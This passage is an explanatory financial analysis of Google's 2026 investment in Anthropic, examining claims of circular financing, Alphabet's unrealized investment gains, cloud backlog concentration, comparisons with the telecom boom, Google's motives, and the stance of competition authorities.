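If overall demand for AI had collapsed, few other customers would want the computing capacity. The chips would be worth the least just when Broadcom had to make up for their lost value. Google would be paying for data centers it had no use for while its Anthropic shares lost most of their value.

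## Is Google paying for its own sales?

Google is partly paying for its own sales. The roughly $30 billion Google has paid under the April commitment equals about a quarter of the $121.3 billion Anthropic must spend with Google by July 2033. But Anthropic gets far more money from its customers and other investors, and it could probably have paid Google without Google's help.

Critics call this kind of arrangement circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that spends money on the supplier's products. They make three claims about Google and Anthropic that often get mixed up:

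- Google's investment inflates its sales.
- Google inflates its profits by raising the recorded value of its Anthropic shares.
- Losses would spread from company to company if demand for AI fell.

Any of these could be true without the others, and the evidence for them differs.

### How a supplier can fund its own sales

Suppose a cloud company buys $10 million of a startup's shares, and the startup spends the $10 million on cloud services that cost $7 million to provide. The cloud company reports $10 million of revenue and $3 million of operating profit. It doesn't report the investment as an expense, because it received shares in return. Yet it has received no money from outside, and it has $7 million less cash than before.

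In effect, the cloud company has traded services for shares. The profit is real if the shares are worth $10 million. But if the startup fails, the company has given its services away, and because it reports the loss later, as a bad investment, its past sales still look healthy.

The day after Anthropic's shares began trading, the economist Dean Baker argued in *Circular Financing Doesn’t End with Nvidia* (2026) that a substantial part of what Anthropic spends on Google's and Amazon's computing comes from the two companies themselves. Some of it comes directly, as cash for shares. Baker thinks they also helped indirectly, because investments by such large companies made other investors more willing to fund Anthropic.

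Baker concedes that there is nothing wrong with a big company investing in a promising startup that is also a customer. The dispute is therefore about how much of the customer's spending depends on the supplier's money. Baker counts only $10 billion from Google in 2026, a third of what Google paid, so the charge that Google is directly funding its own sales is stronger than Baker's numbers suggest.

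### Are Google's sales inflated?

Four comparisons give a sense of scale:

| Comparison | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Google's $30 billion against Anthropic's $121.3 billion minimum | 25% | Google paid within months, while Anthropic pays over seven years |
| Google's $30 billion against the average annual minimum of $16.5 billion | 1.8 years of payments | Anthropic's actual payments may be smaller at first and larger later |
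| Anthropic's revenue against its operating costs, January to September 2026 | 96% | Anthropic's computing bills will rise steeply |
| Google's $10 billion share purchase against the $117 billion Anthropic kept from its listing | 9% | Other suppliers bought shares too |

The first two comparisons use the same $30 billion but cover different periods. Over the whole contract, Anthropic has to find at least $91 billion that Google has not supplied. But until early 2028, Google's investment alone could cover everything Anthropic owes Google at the average rate. So if Google's sales are inflated, the effect is largest now, while investors are using those sales to judge whether its AI spending is paying off.

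The strongest evidence against the charge is that Anthropic's customers covered nearly all of its operating costs, including computing from every supplier, in the first nine months of 2026. EconoTimes reported from the November filing that Anthropic took in $33.242 billion in those months. Its operating loss for the same period was about $1.3 billion.

The claim that Google is paying for its own sales would have been stronger in 2025, when Anthropic's revenue covered only 36% of its operating costs and investors had to supply the rest. Even then, Google is known to have contributed about $1.75 billion that year, or 14% of those costs.

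Revenue from customers isn't perfect evidence of outside demand, though. Some AI startups pay for Claude with their own investors' money. Google is also a customer of Anthropic, and neither company has said how much Google buys. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the nine months came through cloud marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023, according to Lichtenberg. The buyers there are mostly outside businesses, but Google, Amazon and Microsoft take a fee from each sale.

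The listing also brought in a lot of outside money. Of the roughly $117 billion that Zinner reports Anthropic expected to keep, suppliers and other chip companies paid $26 billion, and buyers in the public offering paid the rest. It is now harder to argue, as a critic could before November, that Anthropic's money came mostly from a small circle of funds and suppliers.

#### Which dollars went back to Google?

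Nobody can answer this, because money is interchangeable. Anthropic could pay Google's bills with customers' money and spend Google's investment on salaries, or do the opposite, and its finances would be the same.

How much of Google's investment returns to Google depends on how Anthropic is assumed to spend it. If Anthropic spends the money on Google's services first, all $30 billion goes back. If it spreads the money across its suppliers in proportion to what it has promised them, only about $4 billion does, because Google's contract is about 13% of Anthropic's total commitments. Neither assumption is more correct than the other.

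A better test is what Anthropic would have bought from Google without Google's investment. Anthropic could almost certainly have replaced the money, since it raised about $198 billion from others in 2026, and in April some investors were offering to pay more than twice the valuation that Google paid. It would also have had good reason to buy from Google anyway, because it was short of computing capacity and already ran Claude on TPUs.

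Google might have sold Anthropic less computing capacity without the investment. The companies probably negotiated the investment and the cloud contract together, and TPUs were scarce, so the investment may have helped Anthropic get them ahead of other customers.

The share price also counts against the idea that Google was paying a customer to buy from it. A supplier that wanted to disguise a discount would overpay for the customer's shares, but in its first purchase of 2026 Google apparently paid about half what other investors were offering.

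If applied honestly, Alphabet's accounting policy would prevent it from counting a discount disguised as an investment as revenue. Alphabet deducts cash incentives to customers from its revenue, and it leaves payments to customers out of its order backlog unless it expects distinct goods or services in return. These rules offer little protection when a private company's shares are hard to value, but the prices in Anthropic's later funding rounds make it unlikely that Google overpaid.

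#### How much of Google Cloud's revenue could this be?

Alphabet doesn't disclose how much Anthropic pays it, but Anthropic's computing costs put a rough upper limit on the amount. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion across all suppliers. If Google had received all of it, Anthropic would have supplied 20% of Google Cloud's $44.8 billion revenue. The real share was presumably much lower, because Anthropic's primary provider was Amazon.

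Google Cloud's revenue was 73% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025. Even if Anthropic had supplied the full $8.9 billion in 2026 and nothing the year before, revenue from other customers would have grown 39%. Anthropic can't account for most of Google Cloud's sales, but it could account for a good part of the acceleration in growth.

This limit leaves out the fees Google earns from selling Claude. It could also miss some hardware sales, because Google records the sale of a TPU system when the buyer takes control of it. If another company bought a system and leased it to Anthropic, Google could report the whole sale long before Anthropic had paid most of the rent.

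#### Is there enough demand from other customers?

Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that Google's cloud revenue would have been higher if the company had had more computing capacity to meet demand, according to CRN's *Google Cloud’s $80B Run Rate, 800 Percent AI Growth And $462B Backlog*. If he is right, Google could have sold much of Anthropic's capacity to other customers, and its investment affected who bought the capacity more than how much Google sold.

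Pichai has an obvious interest in describing demand this way, but Google is also buying computing from another company, which it would not do if its own data centers were idle. It agreed to pay SpaceX about $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, 智通财经 reported, or about $30 billion in total.

Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, offered weaker evidence in October. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) quotes him as saying that Google Cloud has 18 product lines that each bring in more than $1 billion a year. That means the 18 lines together bring in at least $18 billion a year, while third-quarter revenue was running at $123 billion a year. Anthropic may also buy from several of the 18 lines.

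Quartz listed OpenAI and Meta among the sources of Google Cloud's new AI business in the third quarter of 2025. Meta can pay from its advertising profits. OpenAI is less reassuring as a customer because, like Anthropic, it depends on investors to pay for computing.

#### Did Google's name bring in the other money?

Baker's indirect argument is harder to test. Investors who were already competing to buy Anthropic's shares before Google's April announcement didn't need Google to reassure them, although Google's support in earlier years may have helped Anthropic attract them.

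The argument is stronger when applied to lenders. Google guaranteed leases, and its credit helped create the buildings that its own sales required. A comparison of cash payments does not include this support.

### Are Google's profits inflated?

In the first half of 2026, Alphabet reported $135.9 billion of gains on its investments in other companies, more than its $80.5 billion operating profit. Almost all of the gains were unrealized, meaning Alphabet had not sold the shares.

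In April, after the first of these gains, the accounting expert Robert Willens told Fortune (2026) it was interesting that such investors can "control or influence the value of one of their own assets" by doing business with a company they have invested in. Fortune put it more bluntly, writing that the more these companies invest in Anthropic, the more profit they can report, even if Anthropic never pays them a dollar.

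#### How Alphabet records a gain

Shares in a private company have no daily market price, so Alphabet records them at what it paid. It changes the value only when someone trades the same or similar shares in that company, or when the investment has clearly lost value. Accountants call this the measurement alternative.

For example, Alphabet initially recorded the shares from Google's first purchase of 2026 at the $10 billion it paid. When investors paid a much higher price in May, the shares became worth about $23 billion, and Alphabet would have reported the $13 billion difference as profit even though it received no cash. If investors in a later round had valued Anthropic at less, Alphabet would have had to report a loss.

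These gains appear below operating profit, in a line called "other income". Google Cloud's revenue and operating profit don't include them:

| 2026 | Operating profit | Gain or loss on shares | Net income |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $39.7 billion | $36.9 billion gain | $62.6 billion |
| Second quarter | $40.8 billion | $99.0 billion gain | $112.2 billion |
| Third quarter | $40.6 billion | $8.7 billion loss | $26.5 billion |

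Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives the third-quarter figures. Alphabet's operating profit barely changed over these nine months, while its net income nearly doubled and then fell by three-quarters. Net income was therefore a very misleading measure of the company's performance, making it look first much better and then much worse than it was.

The gains were unusually large in the second quarter. Fortune (2026) calculated from Alphabet's results that, after tax, they added $77.1 billion to net income and accounted for $6.26 of the $9.11 in earnings per share. The remaining $2.85 was almost exactly what analysts had expected. Analysts evidently don't try to forecast these gains, so a professional investor is unlikely to mistake them for income from advertising or cloud services.

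#### How much of the gain came from Anthropic?

Alphabet doesn't say how much of its investment gains came from Anthropic. Its other very valuable investment is the rocket company SpaceX, and press accounts differ about which contributed more. Molla, in *Google's business did great*, attributed the first-quarter gain largely to private companies such as Anthropic and SpaceX. A Fortune article of 23 July 2026 attributed the second-quarter gain mostly to SpaceX, which listed its shares in June. But 董 relayed a Bloomberg report in which a person familiar with the matter said Anthropic made up most of the $124.3 billion of private holdings Alphabet still had at the end of June.

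These accounts are compatible, because SpaceX was no longer a private holding by then. Alphabet's half-year report also allows a rough split:

1. At the end of June, Alphabet had raised the value of its remaining private holdings by $85.7 billion since it bought them. Its total gain on Anthropic since 2023 could not have been higher.
2. At the end of 2025, the same figure was $44.5 billion, and that still included SpaceX.
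3. The holdings that remained private in June must therefore have gained at least $41.2 billion in the first half of 2026.

Anthropic and the smaller private holdings thus accounted for between $41 billion and $86 billion of the $135.9 billion, or 30% to 63%. SpaceX probably accounted for most of the rest.

Lichtenberg puts Alphabet's reported gain on Anthropic at $117 billion, well above this range. The figure probably covers all of Alphabet's private investments in the first nine months of 2026, including SpaceX before its listing. Their total had already reached $113.6 billion in June.

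#### Did Google set the price?

Willens's concern would be serious if Google could raise Anthropic's valuation by overpaying for a few shares, then mark up the many shares it already owned. For example, an investor with 1.5 billion shares in a company could overpay by $10 a share for another 100 million. It would lose $1 billion on the new shares but report a $15 billion gain on the ones it already held.

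Google doesn't appear to have raised the value of its Anthropic stake through its own purchases. It made its first purchase of 2026 at the price other investors had paid in February, so it created no gain. The price rose in the May round and again at the listing, but other investors supplied most of the money both times.

Google still influences the value of Anthropic's shares indirectly, because its TPUs help Anthropic serve more customers and earn more revenue. But investors normally hope their support will have this effect, and the gain is real if the revenue lasts.

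Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, Alphabet should have a market price for valuing its stake each quarter. Google's older shares were worth roughly $95 billion at May's price and $137 billion at the listing price. If the share price is still near $83 at the end of December, Alphabet may report another gain of around $40 billion, unless it has already raised the value in the third quarter.

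Conversely, a $10 fall in the share price would reduce Alphabet's pretax profit by about $17.7 billion, more than 40% of a normal quarter's operating profit. The public price removes most of the doubt about who sets the value, but it makes Alphabet's net income even less useful as a measure of its own business.

### How much does Google Cloud depend on Anthropic's orders?

Anthropic probably accounts for between a fifth and two-fifths of the sales that Google Cloud has under contract but hasn't yet delivered. Alphabet reports the total, called the revenue backlog, but doesn't give Anthropic's share.

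The higher estimate is based on the $200 billion commitment that Reuters reported in May, citing The Information. That is 43% of Google Cloud's $462 billion backlog at the time.

The contracts Anthropic has disclosed support a lower figure. Alphabet's total backlog had grown to $567.7 billion by the end of September, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic's minimum of $121.3 billion would be 21% of that. This share is slightly too high in one respect, because Anthropic had already used some of the services and the companies probably raised the minimum only in October. But it could also be too low, because Anthropic may have signed other orders that count toward the backlog.

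The timing suggests Anthropic accounted for much of the backlog's growth in early 2026. Pichai said the backlog nearly doubled in the first quarter, which means it rose by more than $200 billion. Anthropic signed its cloud contract in March. The contract would account for about half of the increase if it was worth about $115 billion when signed, or nearly all of it if it was worth $200 billion.

The total backlog grew by about another $100 billion in the following six months, even though Google removed services from the count as it delivered them. Rijo found that the new orders included a $16.8 billion contract with another company in which Google has a minority stake, a joint venture called Crux AI.

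Other cloud companies have the same problem. Anthropic and OpenAI account for more than half of the roughly $2 trillion backlog at the large cloud providers, TechCentral.ie reported. Owning shares in several of these providers may spread an investor's risk less than it appears to, because much of the expected revenue comes from the same two customers.

Alphabet's backlog excludes contracts that customers can cancel, so it is firmer than a sales forecast. But a customer with a binding contract may still be unable to pay. Alphabet expects to turn just over half of its backlog into revenue within two years. Anthropic's contract runs much longer, so Google will depend on Anthropic's finances into the 2030s.

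### Would losses spread if demand fell?

Google could lose money as a supplier, a shareholder and a guarantor at once. This claim is stronger than the other two because it doesn't depend on Google having inflated anything.

Some market participants told 智通财经 in June that they feared trouble at one major AI company could spread quickly to the rest if these companies own each other's shares, buy each other's products and guarantee each other's debts. Before Anthropic's listing, Nigel Green, head of the financial advisory firm deVere, argued that the AI boom funds itself in a loop and that Anthropic was about to pass that loop on to ordinary investors (Gibson, 2026, *Anthropic’s $2trn IPO puts AI’s circular money machine on trial*).

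Green is right that public shareholders now carry some of the risk. But the listing also made Anthropic safer by raising tens of billions of dollars that the company doesn't have to repay. Those shareholders could lose their investment without causing defaults elsewhere, unless they borrowed to buy the shares.

If Claude's sales fell, Google could lose money on its SpaceX shares as well as on Anthropic. Anthropic would probably drop its contract with SpaceX's AI business first, since most of its other contracts are harder to leave. That could lower the price of SpaceX's shares, of which Google owned $94.1 billion at the end of June.

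Anthropic has other ways to reduce its bills. EconoTimes found that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments came with cancellation rights or depended on related agreements. This flexibility makes Anthropic less likely to fail, but it moves part of the risk to suppliers, which may already have ordered chips and built data centers.

#### Could Google absorb the losses?

Google could probably absorb a large loss on its Anthropic stake. If the stake, valued at the listing price, fell by 80%, Google would lose about $118 billion, or roughly nine months of operating profit. That would be painful, but its advertising business would still make money.

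However, Google has less money to spare than its profits suggest. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Google spent $51.4 billion on data centers and other capital projects in the third quarter, and that its free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, was minus $9.1 billion. Rijo reports that Alphabet also has $924.4 billion of purchase commitments. If AI demand collapsed, Google could delay new projects but would still owe money on many of these contracts.

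Google's guarantees to cover payments on other companies' data centers also grew, from $16.9 billion at the end of 2025 to $43.8 billion six months later. Rijo reports that by the end of September, Google's guarantees for data centers and power equipment together totaled $98.5 billion. Only some of these guarantees relate to Anthropic.

Google would rarely lose the full amount of a guarantee. If a tenant defaults, Google can take over the lease and use the building or rent it out. The amount at risk also falls as tenants pay their rent. Neither protection would help much in an industry-wide slump.

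Two people in finance gave 智通财经 a more optimistic view. Christina Minnis of Goldman Sachs accepted that AI infrastructure was somewhat concentrated but said that many new companies were joining the industry. Joe Allen of Bright Meadow said investors had stopped worrying about a lack of demand and now worried about a shortage of infrastructure.

New companies reduce the risk only if they bring in new sources of revenue. Another data center developer that relies on rent from Anthropic is one more company that could be hurt. Allen's point is a better answer for 2026, but it doesn't show what will happen in 2029, when many of today's contracts will still be running.

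### How similar is this to the telecom boom?

Critics of circular financing often compare it to the telecom boom around 2000. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent money to new telephone and internet companies, which used it to buy the makers' equipment. This vendor financing raised sales while the boom lasted, but many of the new companies had too few customers to repay their loans.

In 1998, Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to a customer, Winstar, which sold wireless internet connections to offices. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more. Lucent lost the customer and much of its loan at the same time, as did other equipment makers that had lent to their customers. Lucent reported a loss of about $16 billion that year.

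Like Lucent, Google has invested heavily in a young business that is also a large customer. But Google mostly bought shares, while Winstar had to repay Lucent and could default if it missed a payment. Anthropic never has to repay the $30 billion Google has invested under the April commitment, so that money makes Anthropic less likely to go bankrupt.

The comparison with Lucent's loans works better for Broadcom's agreement to lend Anthropic the rent on its chips, which is close to traditional vendor financing. Google's lease guarantees are also more like Lucent's loans than its shares in Anthropic are, because the guarantees help pay for buildings that will use Google's chips.

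Anthropic is a much stronger customer than Winstar was, with large cash reserves and revenue that nearly covers its operating costs. Google is also stronger than Lucent was, because it earns most of its revenue from advertising and other services, while Lucent depended on selling equipment to an industry that was collapsing.

The shortage of computing capacity is a less reliable difference. In the late 1990s, telecom companies also believed they couldn't lay fiber-optic cable fast enough, but they ended up with far more than they could use. Orders at the peak of a boom can look like lasting demand, especially when buyers order extra because they fear a shortage.

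An AI bust could be worse in one respect, because AI chips lose value much faster than fiber. Unused fiber stayed in the ground and carried internet traffic years later, often for buyers who had paid very little for it. If demand for AI fell for five years and then recovered, the data center buildings and power connections would still be useful, but most of the chips inside would be obsolete.

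## Why does Google fund a company that competes with Gemini?

Google makes money when Claude does well, even when a customer chooses it over Gemini. Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic, rents it computing capacity and keeps a fee when businesses buy Claude through Google Cloud. It probably invested mainly to earn a return on its shares and to grow its cloud and chip businesses. It may also have wanted some protection in case Gemini fell behind, but the stake would make up for only a small part of what Google would lose.

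Alphabet's 2026 securities filings don't name Anthropic, so outsiders have to infer Google's motives from its actions and from what its executives say about the businesses Anthropic affects.

### Where Claude and Gemini compete

The two companies compete mainly for business customers. Lichtenberg notes that Google sells Gemini to many of the same companies Anthropic is pursuing. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and xAI, largely because of its early focus on businesses. The article added that the lead might not last, since Google was raising $80 billion for AI.

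At the end of October, Google released its new flagship model, Gemini 4 Carbon. *谷歌Gemini 4 Carbon深夜屠榜！新季度云收入大涨103%，订单堆到3.7万亿* (王, 2026) reports that Google built it for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and improved its programming and web development. Anthropic sells Claude Code for much the same work. Carbon also topped one AI index, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026).

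Anthropic had just had a difficult quarter, according to Mowshowitz, struggling against OpenAI and others partly because users disliked several versions of its Opus model. Its revenue still grew 47% from the second quarter to the third. Software developers' traffic through Gemini grew 40% over three months, to nearly 32 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a minute. Revenue and traffic are different measures, but both grew so fast that neither company can have grown mainly by taking the other's customers.

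But Anthropic's customers could leave quickly, and two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of its revenue in 2025, according to 龙 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*.

Google is much stronger among consumers. Its Gemini app has passed a billion users. Anthropic earned only $789 million from subscriptions in 2025, or 17% of its revenue, according to the confidential draft of its prospectus, as reported in 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌，招股书揭示估值2万亿美元的Anthropic“云计算大厂依赖症* (2026).

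Anthropic also stays out of Google's most important business, advertising. Rijo (2026) found in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that Anthropic has never sold an advertisement and shows no sign of planning to. Claude could hurt Google's advertising indirectly if people asked it questions they would otherwise type into Google, but there is little sign of this so far. Google's revenue from search and related advertising rose 12% in the third quarter of 2026, and according to Xinhua, Alphabet's Sundar Pichai said search queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years.

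### How Google resells Claude

A business can buy Claude directly from Anthropic or through its account with a cloud provider. If it buys through Google Cloud, Google collects the payment, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Amazon and Microsoft do the same in their own marketplaces.

Many businesses find it convenient to buy Anthropic's models through a cloud provider because they have already approved the provider as a supplier and can pay for everything on one bill. Anthropic gets access to the providers' large sales networks, which it describes in its prospectus as a competitive advantage.

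EconoTimes gives the share of Anthropic's revenue that came through the marketplaces:

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Through cloud marketplaces | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | $5 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | $124 million |
| 2025 | $4.585 billion | 47% | $2.16 billion |
| January to September 2026 | $33.242 billion | 44% | $14.6 billion |

The share has begun to fall. EconoTimes reported that it was 48% in the first half of 2026, so it must have been about 40% in the third quarter for the nine-month figure to be 44%. Anthropic sold roughly $10 billion directly in that quarter, more than in the first half.

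Anthropic does not disclose how the sales divide among the three clouds. The 2025 figure reportedly covers Amazon and Google, but the draft gave only their combined total. Google's share of the $14.6 billion in 2026 is therefore unknown.

#### How large is the fee?

Reuters calculated from the draft prospectus that Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about $351 million in 2025, or 16 cents for each dollar of sales through their clouds.

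The rate appears to have been much higher in 2026. Lichtenberg cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's fees to these partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of the year. Marketplace sales in that period were about $7.8 billion, so the fees came to at least 35 cents per dollar of sales.

The cloud providers may have raised their rates, or Anthropic may have sold more through arrangements that give them a larger share. The two news agencies may also have counted different payments. If the rate did double, that would suggest the cloud providers have a lot of bargaining power over Anthropic.

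The fees are a minor reason for Google to support Anthropic. Even at the higher rate of 35 cents per dollar, all three clouds together would have earned about $5.1 billion from Claude in the first nine months of 2026. That equals 7% of Google Cloud's revenue in the same period, and Google would have received only part of the $5.1 billion.

The way Anthropic accounts for these fees also affects how large its revenue looks. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through Google Cloud and Google keeps $16, Anthropic reports $100 of revenue and $16 of marketing and partner costs. OpenAI has told investors and employees that this method inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic says accounting rules require it to report the full amount because it sets the price and provides the service.

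### Was Google after a financial return?

Google made its first purchase in 2026 at less than half the price other investors were offering, which is good evidence that it was investing for financial return. Almost any investor would have taken that deal, whatever it thought of Gemini's prospects.

Google's later purchases were less of a bargain. In November it paid the same $83 a share as everyone else. It could have let its option lapse, but it used it in full three weeks after releasing Gemini 4 Carbon, so it evidently still wanted more of Anthropic when its own model was doing well.

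A return on the shares doesn't explain the whole relationship. Google can refuse Anthropic's requests for money unless Anthropic meets conditions in certain computing contracts. An ordinary investment fund might care about those contracts too, but it would be unlikely to guarantee leases on data centers that Anthropic uses, as Google does.

### Cloud sales and chips

Google Cloud has become Alphabet's main source of growth. Its revenue doubled to $30.71 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that gain accounted for about three-fifths of the increase in Alphabet's total revenue. Google Cloud's operating profit tripled from $3.59 billion to $11.12 billion.

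Anthropic's contract is large even by this standard. The average annual minimum equals 13% of Google Cloud's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

But Google was short of computing capacity in 2026 and could have sold much of Anthropic's share to other customers. Those customers might not have offered a commitment lasting until 2033. According to 财联社's *云积压订单超5000亿美元也难救股价* (2026), Alphabet sharply raised its spending forecast for the year on its July earnings call and acknowledged pressure on short-term profits. Its shares fell more than 3% after the results, although Google Cloud's order backlog had passed $500 billion. A customer that promises to pay for seven years could make such spending easier to defend, provided investors believe that the customer can pay.

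#### Did Google need Anthropic to prove its chips?

Google now wants to sell TPUs to companies that run them in their own buildings. That shift was a main theme of Alphabet's October earnings call, according to 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

A company used to Nvidia's chips has reason to hesitate before switching to Google's TPUs. It would have to adapt its software, and Gemini's success shows only that TPUs work for the company that designed them. Anthropic is a more convincing example because it also uses Nvidia's and Amazon's chips and can compare all three. It has already agreed to buy more TPU capacity for delivery from 2028.

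However, Anthropic had already ordered up to a million TPUs in October 2025, so Google didn't need the April commitment to get this example. The new money probably helped Anthropic use the chips on a larger scale, which is useful to Google but does less to strengthen the example. Some buyers may also discount praise from a customer that Google partly owns.

### How good a hedge is the stake?

Google's stake in Anthropic looks like a hedge, an investment that gains value when something else the investor owns loses value. If Claude outcompeted Gemini, Google's Anthropic shares would be worth more.

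The hedge covers only a small part of the loss. Suppose a company moves $1 million of annual spending from Gemini to Claude:

| What Google would receive | If the company buys Claude from Anthropic | If it buys through Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace fee | Nothing | $160,000 to $350,000 |
| Extra computing sales to Anthropic | About $70,000 | About $70,000 |
| Total per year | About $70,000 | $230,000 to $420,000 |

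The computing estimate assumes that Anthropic spends 55% of its revenue on computing, as it did in the first half of 2026, and that Google gets 13% of that, in line with its share of Anthropic's commitments. Google would also save the cost of running Gemini for the lost customer. Its Anthropic shares would gain value, but 87% of the increase in Anthropic's value would go to other shareholders.

The example does show why Google would rather sell Claude than keep it off Google Cloud. If Google didn't offer Claude, customers who prefer it could buy it elsewhere, and Google would lose the fee and perhaps their other cloud business.

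The stake would protect Google even less if OpenAI overtook both companies or demand for AI fell, because Gemini and Anthropic would suffer together.

The hedge probably mattered more at the beginning. Google first invested in early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and before Google had released its own chatbot to the public. Its AI business looked vulnerable, and a few hundred million dollars was a cheap precaution. By 2026 it was putting far more into its own AI. The roughly $30 billion it paid Anthropic that year equals less than two months of its capital spending at the third-quarter rate.

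Lichtenberg points out that Microsoft made a similar choice when it rescued Apple in 1997. It bought $150 million of nonvoting shares in Apple, whose computers competed with Windows. Microsoft also sold Office to Mac users, so Apple's survival preserved a customer base for it. Google depends less on Anthropic's survival, but it also sells to its competitor's customers.

### Keeping Anthropic from relying on Amazon

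Amazon began investing in Anthropic in the third quarter of 2023. Google's promise of up to $2 billion became public that October, so it may have been partly a response. Without a second supplier, Anthropic might have built all its software around Amazon's chips, and its growth would have benefited Amazon alone.

The timing in 2026 doesn't suggest another response, because Google signed its agreement first, although it may have known that Amazon was negotiating.

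Google more likely wanted to prevent any other cloud provider from having Anthropic to itself than to secure Anthropic exclusively. It does not have exclusivity, since Anthropic still calls Amazon its primary cloud provider and also has large contracts with Microsoft and SpaceXAI. Google did achieve the narrower aim, although Anthropic had good reasons of its own to use several suppliers.

### What could Google do with its position?

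Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It calls the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, made a similar criticism in November 2026.

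#### Information

Anthropic warns that cloud providers can see its prices and commercial terms on their own platforms. If a bank buys Claude through Google Cloud, for example, Google knows roughly what the bank pays and could offer Gemini for slightly less. Anthropic has no comparable information about Gemini's customers.

The cloud providers may also learn about Anthropic's operations and use that knowledge in their competing businesses. A provider sees how much computing capacity a customer orders and when the customer wants it. A sudden large order could suggest that Anthropic was about to train a new model, even if Google knew nothing about the model.

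Google can see only part of Anthropic's business this way. It doesn't handle Anthropic's direct sales or its sales through Amazon and Microsoft, and it can't fully infer Anthropic's plans from its TPU orders because Anthropic also uses other companies' chips.

#### Scarce capacity

Google has to divide its TPUs among Gemini, Anthropic and its other cloud customers. Anthropic warns that cloud providers may put their own needs first. According to 龙, Anthropic also says that what these providers know about its prices could influence how much capacity they give it and how hard they promote Claude.

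For example, suppose a new data center opens three months late, just as Google wants to train the next Gemini model. Google could use its available capacity for Gemini and make Anthropic wait. Claude's customers would then run into usage limits, and some might switch to Gemini.

Google's stake gives it a reason not to do this. If such delays cut Anthropic's share price by 10%, Google's stake would lose about $15 billion in value, more than a third of Alphabet's operating profit in the third quarter. Google would also risk losing later computing orders. But the managers who run Gemini may care more about winning customers than about Alphabet's investment gains.

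#### Payments

Amazon and Google also temporarily hold some of Anthropic's money. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and the two companies were responsible for collecting 60% of it, up from 42% a year earlier. Anthropic warns that a dispute or delay could hurt its cash flow, even where it has its own contract with the customer. Its cash reserves are large enough that it could survive a long delay.

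### What protects Anthropic?

Google has no voting rights in Anthropic and, as of 2025, had no board seat or board observer, but these limits don't restrict what it learns as Anthropic's supplier and reseller.

Anthropic's other sales channels probably protect it more. It makes more than half of its sales directly, and it could steer new customers away from Google Cloud if Google misused what it knew about Anthropic's customers. It can also move some work to Amazon's or Nvidia's chips, but only if those suppliers have spare capacity.

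Some of the TPUs belong to the special-purpose companies that lease them to Anthropic, so Google can't simply reassign those chips to Gemini. But Anthropic still depends on Google and Broadcom for new TPUs.

The cloud contract may give weaker protection. Unlike Anthropic's contract with Microsoft, it doesn't let Anthropic cancel capacity solely because it is never delivered. Zinner notes that the minimum payment has some adjustments and exceptions, which may cover late deliveries. The contract may also bar Google Cloud from sharing Anthropic's information with the Gemini team, but Anthropic blacked out so much of the published version that outsiders can't check.

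### Has Google harmed Anthropic?

There is no public evidence that Google has used Anthropic's information to win customers or held back capacity to help Gemini. The warnings in the prospectus describe what might happen, and companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Claude was short of computing power in 2026, but so was Google, and Anthropic attributed its shortage to its own rapid growth. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was more than three times its first-quarter revenue, which would have been hard to achieve if a major supplier had been withholding chips from it.

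Subtle harm would be hard to detect. A customer who chose Gemini after a well-timed discount would not know what prompted it, and Anthropic might not know either. Marketplace fees would be easier to check. If Anthropic published the rate each cloud charges, investors could see whether Google takes a larger cut than Amazon and Microsoft, and whether that cut is growing.

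## What have competition authorities done about Google's stake?

No competition authority has made Google sell its Anthropic shares or stop buying more. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied the relationship in 2024 and published a report but brought no case. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided the same year that it had no power to review the relationship. The US Justice Department asked a court to make Google give up its AI investments, then dropped the request. All of this happened before Google made the April 2026 commitment, at a time when it had invested about a tenth of what it has now.

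### When is a minority stake illegal?

In the United States, Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 bans a company from buying another company's stock if the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". The ban applies to stakes of any size, even if the buyer doesn't gain control. The law exempts investors who buy stock solely as an investment and don't use it to reduce competition. Google would have trouble relying on this exemption because it is also Anthropic's supplier, reseller and competitor.

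The 2023 Merger Guidelines from the FTC and the Justice Department describe three ways a partial stake can harm competition. The investor may influence the other company, for instance through votes or a board seat. It may compete less hard, because it earns part of the profit on sales it loses to that company. It may also learn the other company's secrets. Taking away an investor's votes reduces its influence but doesn't change its incentives or its access to information.

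A stake of Google's size has a fairly small effect on its incentive to raise prices. Suppose Google raised a Gemini price and lost customers who had brought it $100 million of profit. If half of that business went to Claude and was equally profitable there, Anthropic would gain $50 million, and Google's 13.4% share would be $6.7 million. If Google owned all of Anthropic, it would recover the full $50 million and have much more reason to raise the price.

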